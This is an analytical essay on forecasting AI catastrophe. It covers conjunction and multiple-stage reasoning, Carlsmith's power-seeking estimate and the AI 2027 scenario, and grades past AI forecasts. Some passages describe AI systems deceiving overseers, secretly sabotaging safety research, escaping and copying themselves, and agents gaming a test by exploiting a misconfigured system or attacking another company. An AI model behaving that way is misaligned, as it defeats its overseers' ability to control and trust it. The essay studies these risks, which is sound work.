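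Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation, so rising wages can't refute the forecast. They suggest measuring control more directly, for example by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The table applies this idea to four steps of the argument.

| Step | What to measure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
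|---|---|---|---|
| Firms stop needing workers | Hours and pay in the industries that use AI most | Both fall for years while output grows | Pay keeps up with output |
| Owners lose control to AI systems | Spending that no person approves, and how often boards overrule AI | Spending soars and boards stop intervening | Boards still overrule AI regularly |
| Governments stop listening | How closely policy follows public opinion where AI firms pay most of the taxes | The link weakens as their share of taxes grows | The link holds |
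| People can't take control back | What it costs organisations to return decisions to people | The cost climbs until nobody tries | Organisations keep doing it cheaply |

The last line matters most, because without it the loss isn't permanent. It is also the easiest to test deliberately. A hospital, bank or ministry could switch off its AI systems for a day each year and record which decisions its staff could still make. If staff could make fewer decisions each year, that would be a better warning than any figure for labour's share of income.

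## How added detail changes the probability of a forecast

A pathway to catastrophe needs several things to happen, and several things together are never more likely than any one of them alone. This is the conjunction rule. For two events A and B, it follows from

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where "P(B given A)" means the probability of B if A happens. That number can't be more than 1, so multiplying by it can't raise the total. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^6, or 26%. Every step is likely, but the story is probably false.

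People can wrongly judge a detailed story to be more likely than its ending alone, and they can underestimate the probability of an event when it is presented as a long list of steps.

### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence of the first mistake in 1983. Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second forecast could come true only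 if the first did too, but it included a reason for the two countries to break off relations.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the first group's estimate may have been too low because they had not thought of an invasion. But people make the same mistake when they see both versions. In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, 58% of 115 students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack.

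In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses the Polish experiment to warn about futurists who add many details to their predictions. By the same reasoning, the Sable story must be less likely than its ending. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since they claim to know only the ending.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes a more general explanation, which is that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. Spelling out what an event includes therefore makes it seem more likely. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes," although the two mean the same thing. Spelling out what could happen instead makes the event seem less likely. So someone who lists five ways AI could kill everyone will tend to get higher estimates of extinction than someone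 who lists five ways people could stop it. Later experiments found, however, that listing atypical examples of an event could lower people's estimates of its probability.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well experts predict politics, tested what happens when experts imagine many scenarios, an exercise that consultants sell to companies as a cure for overconfidence. He had experts imagine various ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts' forecasts also got worse, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

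The exercise misled open-minded specialists the most, although open-minded experts usually forecast better in Tetlock's research. Experts who saw everything through one big theory dismissed the odd scenarios and did better, partly because Canada stayed together. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so taking a break-up seriously was more reasonable than it looks from those experts' scores. Dogmatism also has drawbacks. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently.

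A simple correction is to scale the probabilities so that they total 100%. If an expert's estimates total 158%, dividing each by 1.58 turns a 40% chance into about 25%. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped lead, taught this rule to some of its forecasters as part of their training in developing scenarios. *Better forecasting* describes the project's training, which took less than an hour a year, as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgment. Imagining scenarios therefore doesn't have to make forecasts worse, as long as the forecaster also keeps track of the other possibilities.

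### Lists of steps that make an event look too unlikely

In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% for all six. By the following spring Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

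Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and described three mistakes behind it. People forget how much they would have changed their minds if the early steps had already happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid giving any step a very high probability for fear of sounding overconfident, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps.

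The first of these errors can be large. Suppose an AI agent has to get past six security checks and has an 80% chance at each. If the checks are independent, it has a 26% chance of passing them all. Now suppose half of all companies have such poor security that the agent passes every check, while at the other half it has a 60% chance at each. Averaged across companies, its chance at each check is still 80%, but its chance of passing all six is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^6, or 52%. If it passes the first five checks, its chance of passing the sixth is 97%, because the company is probably one with poor security.

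The conjunction rule is exact if each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying steps is not in itself a fallacy. One former participant in the Good Judgment Project said its top forecasters multiplied steps all the time. Yudkowsky had also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman answered that his probabilities already allowed for the earlier steps, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. One nomination is also weak evidence against the method, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

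### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

The most carefully argued estimate of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He estimates the probability that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened.

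| Step | Chance | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all humans permanently lose power. | 40% | 5.4% |
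| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also doubted his argument more generally. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

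Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, so the result depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. To guard against this, Carlsmith had also calculated a three-step version, which came to about 5% too. But he had chosen its probabilities to be consistent with the longer version, so the match doesn't show that the number of steps made no difference.

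Soares put his own numbers into both versions. He got 77% with three steps and about 69% with six, so splitting the argument lowered his answer even though he was watching out for the problem. But that 8-point difference is small compared to the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, so most of their disagreement is about AI rather than how the argument is split. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends applying one's own probabilities to another person's steps, and doing so here shows where the two men differ. Both think such systems are likely to arrive by 2070, with Carlsmith at 65% and Soares at 85%. They differ most on whether unsafe systems would go on to take power from humanity permanently, which Carlsmith puts at 20% and Soares at 95%.

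Soares also pointed out that the same method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and do it well. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% makes the chance of survival 22.5%. He didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show how much the result depends on which outcome someone breaks into steps.

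Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. For example, researchers who weren't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. He thinks some claims do need many things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and, right after that, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A good argument should have as many steps as the claim needs.

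Carlsmith also doubted that he had overlooked many routes, because nearly any story in which AI seizes power includes enormous damage and people losing control. This is a good defence of his list, but it applies only to AI systems that seek power. His estimate deliberately excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI, and it wouldn't cover Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story. He accepted that his fourth and fifth steps might be more closely linked than he had assumed. If so, his estimate should be higher.

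### Many routes to the same outcome

Several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If AI could cause extinction in five independent ways, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%.

Routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, however. All three of RAND's routes require an AI system that aims to cause extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a system will exist, and that if it does, each of five routes has a 15% chance of working, independently of the others. Each route alone has a 3% chance (0.2 × 0.15). The chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.85^5), or about 11%, compared with about 14% if the five 3% routes were fully independent. This difference grows with the number of routes.

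| Routes, each with a 3% chance | Total if they are independent | Total if they share a condition that is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 11% |
| 20 | 46% | 19% |
| 50 | 78% | 20% |

If every route to an outcome requires the same condition, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that condition, however many routes someone thinks of. A long list of ways AI could kill everyone is therefore weak evidence that it will, unless there is also good reason to expect a system that would try.

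The calculation also helps in choosing defences. Blocking one of the five routes completely would cut the total from 11.1% to only 9.6%, while halving the chance of the shared condition would cut it to 5.6%.

Soares makes a much stronger claim about routes to ruin in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks most possible futures end in ruin and only a narrow course avoids it. If he is right, ruling out one route after another would hardly reduce the risk. But he would have to show that each failure he lists leads to ruin by itself, which takes several further assumptions. For instance, having less than 20 years to prepare leads to ruin only if people can't make AI safe in that time.

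### The chess comparison

People who are confident that AI will cause a catastrophe but can't say how often compare superintelligence to a great chess player. An amateur who plays Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict his moves. An amateur who could always predict them could play as well as he does. A forecast of how a contest will end requires far less to be true than a forecast of the moves, so by the conjunction rule it can be much more probable.

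However, the amateur's confidence comes from a record of past games. Chess players have ratings, and a standard formula turns the difference d between two ratings into the stronger player's expected share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 1,200 gives 99.9%. Statisticians could check these figures against millions of games, but nobody can check the odds of taking over the world that way. A sceptic replying to 80,000 Hours objected that there is "no test data" for subjugating all of humanity.

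Chess also has fixed rules and gives both players equal pieces. A grandmaster who began without a queen would normally lose to another grandmaster, and an AI system would begin without an army or a power station. Carlsmith similarly writes that an AI system's success would depend on the opposition it faced as well as on its abilities. Outside chess, the lack of fixed rules could help either side. A superintelligence might find a strategy that nobody knew existed, but people could unplug the computers it runs on.

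Chess players also can't get outside help during a game. An amateur with a chess program on a phone would beat Carlsen, and people facing a hostile AI system might have other AI systems to help them. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether, as Karnofsky worries, those systems would side with the hostile one. A system far better than people at everything would probably defeat people who couldn't switch it off and had no comparable help. Sceptics mostly doubt that this situation will arise, and the chess comparison is not evidence that it will.

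The comparison would be more convincing for narrower contests with a track record. If AI systems regularly broke into realistic networks defended by the best human teams, people could confidently predict further break-ins without knowing which flaw the next attacker would use.

80,000 Hours compares worrying about AI now to worrying about nuclear weapons in 1945. Nobody could have predicted then how a nuclear war might start. India and Pakistan did not yet exist as separate states, and few people would have guessed that the Soviet Union would collapse. But people were right to worry. The example is a better reason to be concerned about a catastrophe than to be confident that one will happen, since no nuclear war has happened since 1945. People in 1945 also knew what the weapon was and had seen what it did to two cities. People worried about AI today are closer to the position of the physicist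 Leo Szilard in 1933, when he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible but didn't know what a bomb would look like.

### Whether a forecast without details can guide action

Dubber and Lazar object that most arguments about loss of control, including Yudkowsky's warnings and *Gradual Disempowerment*, show only that a catastrophe is conceivable and don't help anyone decide what to do. They write that such arguments suggest people could safely wait for clearer signs before responding, unless AI's abilities jump suddenly and unexpectedly.

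Carlsmith gives several reasons not to wait. More capable systems will be better at judging which misbehaviour people would catch, so signs of trouble may become rarer while the danger grows. Developers may also fix only the visible problem. If they punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. And people may see a warning and still not act. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

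A general forecast can also justify general measures. Someone who expects a misaligned system to cause a disaster, by whatever means, has reason to support research on alignment, better monitoring of AI agents, or a slowdown in development. In the five-route example, these measures would make the shared condition less likely.

Dubber and Lazar are right about more specific defences, though. A forecast that AI will kill everyone doesn't help a water company decide whether to install manual controls, or a health ministry decide whether to sequence more viruses. These measures are also easier to justify than a halt to AI development, because they cost much less and would help against human attackers too. A government that is unsure about the whole argument could still adopt them, but only if somebody has worked out the details.

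### Choosing which details to ask about

An intermediate event can make a forecast more useful without becoming part of it. Instead of predicting that B will happen and then A, a forecaster can estimate how likely A would be with and without B:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

This leaves the probability of A unchanged and shows what evidence would move it. The difficulty is in choosing B.

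In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of doing this at the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They asked each for the probability that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and which events, each at least 10% likely, would most change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

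A question about a likely event that would change a forecast moderately can be more useful than one about an unlikely event that would change it a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction is 10% likely. Event X has a 50% chance of happening, and would move the estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Event Y has only a 1% chance of happening, and would move the estimate to 60% if it happened and about 9.5% if it didn't. Learning whether X happened would change the estimate by 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for Y. McCaslin and colleagues used a more elaborate measure that also depends on the size of the change and the chance of the event.

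They compared their questions to the AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Among later questions, theirs were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. It provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect question would, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the public sites.

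Another high-scoring question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country will do at least one of several things, such as stopping 5% or more of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year. These details are precise, but unlike those in a dated story about a takeover, they don't specify a company, motive or sequence of events. People who disagree about whether AI will cause extinction could still agree on whether any of these things had happened.

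The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while the experts also cared about whether anyone had managed to align AI. The groups were small, and the experts were all highly concerned about AI while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so we can't tell from the study whether forecasting skill or prior opinion explains the difference. The method also required more than 20 long interviews, and participants often had to make difficult estimates quickly.

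Its biggest weakness is that it measures how much people expect to change their minds. Someone might say that an AI system blocking voters would double their estimate of extinction, then dismiss it as an ordinary software fault if it actually happened. The researchers hope to check this from 2030, when the first questions have answers.

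## How detailed AI forecasts have turned out

Some detailed forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. The best known are by Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued with titotal about nanotechnology. He published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. After leaving OpenAI, he published a longer scenario with four co-authors in April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

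### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo began the essay by describing 2022. He then assumed that description was right, used it to describe 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the essay quickly. Five years later he went over the results in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The table shows grades for six of his claims.

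| Claim | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over chips with export controls. | The United States restricted exports in late 2022. | Right, but it happened sooner |
| In 2025 developers care less about making models bigger and more about having them work longer before answering. | Models that reason at length became standard. | Right |
| In 2026 hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots. | More than a billion do. | Right, but too low |
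| New factories begin to end the chip shortage in 2024. | The factories were late and the shortage got worse. | Wrong |
| By 2026 AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, China's Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. | People still mostly share the same platforms. | Wrong |
| AI propaganda gets more powerful "surprisingly fast". | Nobody outside the platforms and the propagandists has good measurements. | Too vague |

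He also expected AI assistants that could browse and shop for people to arrive by 2026, and they did. But he thought developers would build them by training AI on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. An AI system played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, but it had little to do with the later assistants, which developers trained on programming, mathematics and web research. He says he was partly right in predicting that chatbots would talk about their pains and pleasures and call the system rigged.

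Kokotajlo's biggest miss was propaganda. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about it, but that its effect might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone noticing. Unless he can say what evidence would count against that, this part of the forecast is as hard to refute as other claims about hidden influence.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and found 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. For 2022, 7 of 9 claims were completely right, compared with 7 of 16 for 2024. The numbers are small, but one would expect a forecast that builds each year on the last to become less accurate.

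This is a very good record for an essay written in 2021, when few people expected anything like what it predicted. It may also be partly luck. The essay is famous because it did well, and hardly anyone would remember any equally detailed scenarios that failed.

The graded part also leaves out the most important prediction, that AI would take over the world in 2027. Kokotajlo later explained that the takeover was in his unfinished draft for that year. He found it difficult to write about, so he published only the years before it.

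### *AI 2027* and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems take over the programming and then the rest of the research. Staff later find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the story splits into two alternative endings.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. Its successors deceive everyone about their aims while helping the United States build huge numbers of robots. In mid-2030 they kill everyone by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, the attack that Buterin disputed. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and the government combines the leading AI projects and brings in outside experts. The combined project builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers, and humanity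 survives, though a small committee holds enormous power.

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The two can differ by years. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and a smaller chance to each later year. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029.

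In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the dates in AI 2027 matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning progress would be slower about four times out of five.

### How the authors graded it

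The scenario contains many numbers, which makes it possible to compare its pace with real progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%.

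The whole plot depends on AI speeding up AI research, but the speed-up was only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point, partly because they had overestimated it at the start. The overall figure also depends on how they average. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The update dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the two estimates aren't fully comparable. Revenue has since been well above the story's forecast, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone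 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

Most of the claims without numbers were on track in February, though some were easy to get right. For example, companies already had written rules for their models' behavior when the authors predicted such rules. The claims about politics and institutions were less accurate. By August, the Chinese government had apparently not merged its country's AI projects, and leading American companies did not have the security described in the story. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen.

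The race between American companies is also closer than in the story, where OpenBrain leads by three to nine months. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (Veld, 2026) describes an alternative scenario in which two rivals are only one month behind. A leader with such close rivals would find it much harder to stop and replace a misaligned system, so the slowdown ending now looks less likely.

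### Changing dates and the critics

The authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than their previous model had. A major reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

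The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, came out on November 10. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose to keep over its entire human research staff. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

Their main reason is a METR report estimating that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. By this measure, progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and they aren't sure why it was wrong.

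titotal had attacked the original model in June 2025. It extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and one version assumed that each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then all the doublings that will ever happen take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T = 5, AI could do tasks of unlimited length within 50 months, whether it starts from tasks of one second or one hour, so the conclusion comes mostly from the assumption. The authors also found an error in a graph they had published. In their August update, they concede that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will speed up, and they give the most weight to another method. Lifland had never fully trusted the old model, which forecast superhuman programming in December 2028, while his own median was 2030.

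Critics of the November revision mostly question the evidence for the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the answers are implausible. By his calculation, if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon outdo experts in other fields, where data may be much harder to collect.

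*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with records of real research work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, AI in the scenario can handle tasks more than 110 times as long as those it handled at either company. This is strong evidence that task lengths measured on tidy tests don't carry over to ordinary work. But Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so he and METR could both be right.

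### Forecasts given as probabilities

Most forecasters give probabilities rather than write stories. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the probabilities of many events and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

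In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts on questions that already had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
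| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI achieved it in July 2025. These four questions are closely related, so the errors on them are more like one large mistake than four separate ones. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

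Todd found that superforecasters had again underestimated AI the most in a newer panel run by the same institute. Todd himself had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but he expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

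The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about timing. Todd found that developments they expected in six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now.

### Capabilities, the order of events and the form of harm

Forecasters have done best at predicting capabilities. Progress was somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted and much faster than most probability forecasts predicted, but all of them correctly predicted that AI would keep improving. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also got the broad order of technical steps right, from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then to agents.

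The order of political events has been harder to predict than the order of technical advances. The United States imposed chip controls about two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the Chinese mergers described in *AI 2027* have not happened. This isn't surprising, because agents could not arrive before models that follow instructions, while a government can ban exports at any time.

The form that harm would take has been the hardest thing to predict. Much of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is about propaganda, which turned out to matter much less than he feared, and it doesn't mention AI agents breaking into companies. He correctly predicted that in 2025 researchers would set up situations in which AI systems behaved treacherously, and that people would argue about what the results meant.

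*AI 2027* came closer to the attack on Hugging Face. It said that training an AI system to program and browse the web would also make it "a good hacker". In its story for January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team concludes that a system called Agent-2 could break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. But the team describes only what Agent-2 could do if it wanted to survive on its own, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company to find out how a test was scored. Dubber and Lazar had described AI agents carrying out long cyberattacks by themselves, but they expected the attacks to come from armed forces.

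The closest precedent was a real event, which OpenAI reported in September 2024. During a hacking test, its o1 model could not reach the target because the target had failed to start, so the model found a badly configured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. Anyone who took this seriously could have predicted that better models would break out of later tests for the same reason. No well-known forecast seems to have predicted that hundreds of agents would do so together. Forecasters therefore predicted the right kind of method, but mostly failed to predict the actor, the target and the motive.

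### Forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened

Forecasts of human extinction can't build up a record like this, because nobody would be left to score them after an extinction, and survival would give low forecasts nearly the same score. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. If humanity survives AI until 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will score about 0.00001 and the experts' 3% will score 0.0009, a tiny difference even though the experts' estimate is about eight times as high.

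The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 1% every year, humanity would have about a 95% chance of getting through any five years without one.

A good record on capabilities helps with one part of the problem:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(catastrophe given that it does)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will become capable enough by 2035 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, for a combined chance of 3%. If recent progress persuades them to raise the first number to 60%, the combined chance rises to 6%. The second number stays the same because it depends on what AI systems aim for and how people respond. Kokotajlo's success in forecasting chatbots and agents is little evidence about either, and he and others have done worst at forecasting politics and the form of harm. He told Collier that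 his record should change people's minds somewhat, but that *AI 2027* might be harder to get right because it covers more technological changes than the essay did.

In the tournament, people who were more accurate about the near future did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction, so finding the best short-term forecasters would not settle how large that risk is.

Events can still publicly confirm or refute some of the predicted steps toward a catastrophe. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain discovers in late 2027 that Agent-4 has been secretly undermining the company's safety research. Unlike any test score, such a discovery at a real company would be a reason to raise the second number. If nothing like this happens by the end of 2027, the scenario's dates will have been wrong, but it could still happen later.

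## Whether vivid scenarios inform or distract

A scenario can be useful even if it never comes true, because it may help a company or government find a weakness in time to fix it. It can also do harm by frightening people about the wrong thing, long before anyone can check its predicted dates. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is still disagree about whether to tell such stories.

### Complaints about vague warnings

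Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic contained no scenario, and critics disliked that too. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that the post gave the public and regulators nothing to act on. Coxon did not propose a law, name a project to shut down, or release emails showing that managers had ignored warnings. Forlini expected the post to create more anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting".

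Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every person. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, has never seen anyone do this well. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt, but finds its account of how the killing would happen weak.

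Forlini mostly wants evidence of what companies have done and a proposal for what to do next, while Marcus wants the story. A report can provide one without the other. For example, METR's account of the break-in at Hugging Face has the dates and missed warnings that Forlini asks for but doesn't describe a route to extinction.

The subtitle of the economist Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) is "We need to make skeptics properly scared." A little over two weeks earlier, he had published a story that might scare them, in *Here’s how we’re all going to die* (Smith, 2026). In 2029, a 16-year-old whose crush has rejected him decides that humanity doesn't deserve to live. He asks a Chinese AI model with its safeguards removed to design 100 contagious viruses and have a laboratory post them to him. The model does exactly what he asks, so it isn't misaligned.

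### What a concrete story makes possible

The boy needs a model that can design working viruses, a laboratory that will make them for a teenager, and a disease that spreads widely before doctors notice. A virologist can judge the first requirement, a laboratory manager the second, and a public health official the third, all without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

The story also suggests placing a safeguard at the laboratory. Smith's teenager has professionals do the laboratory work that most beginners failed to do in the trial by Hong and colleagues, so the laboratory's checks on its customers and their orders matter a great deal. A government can require such checks without regulating AI.

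*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this more systematically. Chin breaks a scenario into a hazard (a possible source of harm), an event that releases the harm, and a consequence, then draws the steps between them as a flowchart and looks for places to intervene. The table shows four of Chin's six examples.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Where safeguards fit |
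|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A model with biological capabilities | Someone releases a pathogen | Mass deaths | Limit what the model can do, or make a pandemic less likely or less severe |
| Cyberattack | A model that can hack | Someone attacks | Damage to infrastructure | Limit what the model can do, strengthen defences, or limit the damage |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It makes biological weapons and drones | Extinction | Mostly before the hazard exists, by halting development |
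| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces workers | People lose their autonomy | Mostly afterwards, by managing AI's role and meeting people's needs |

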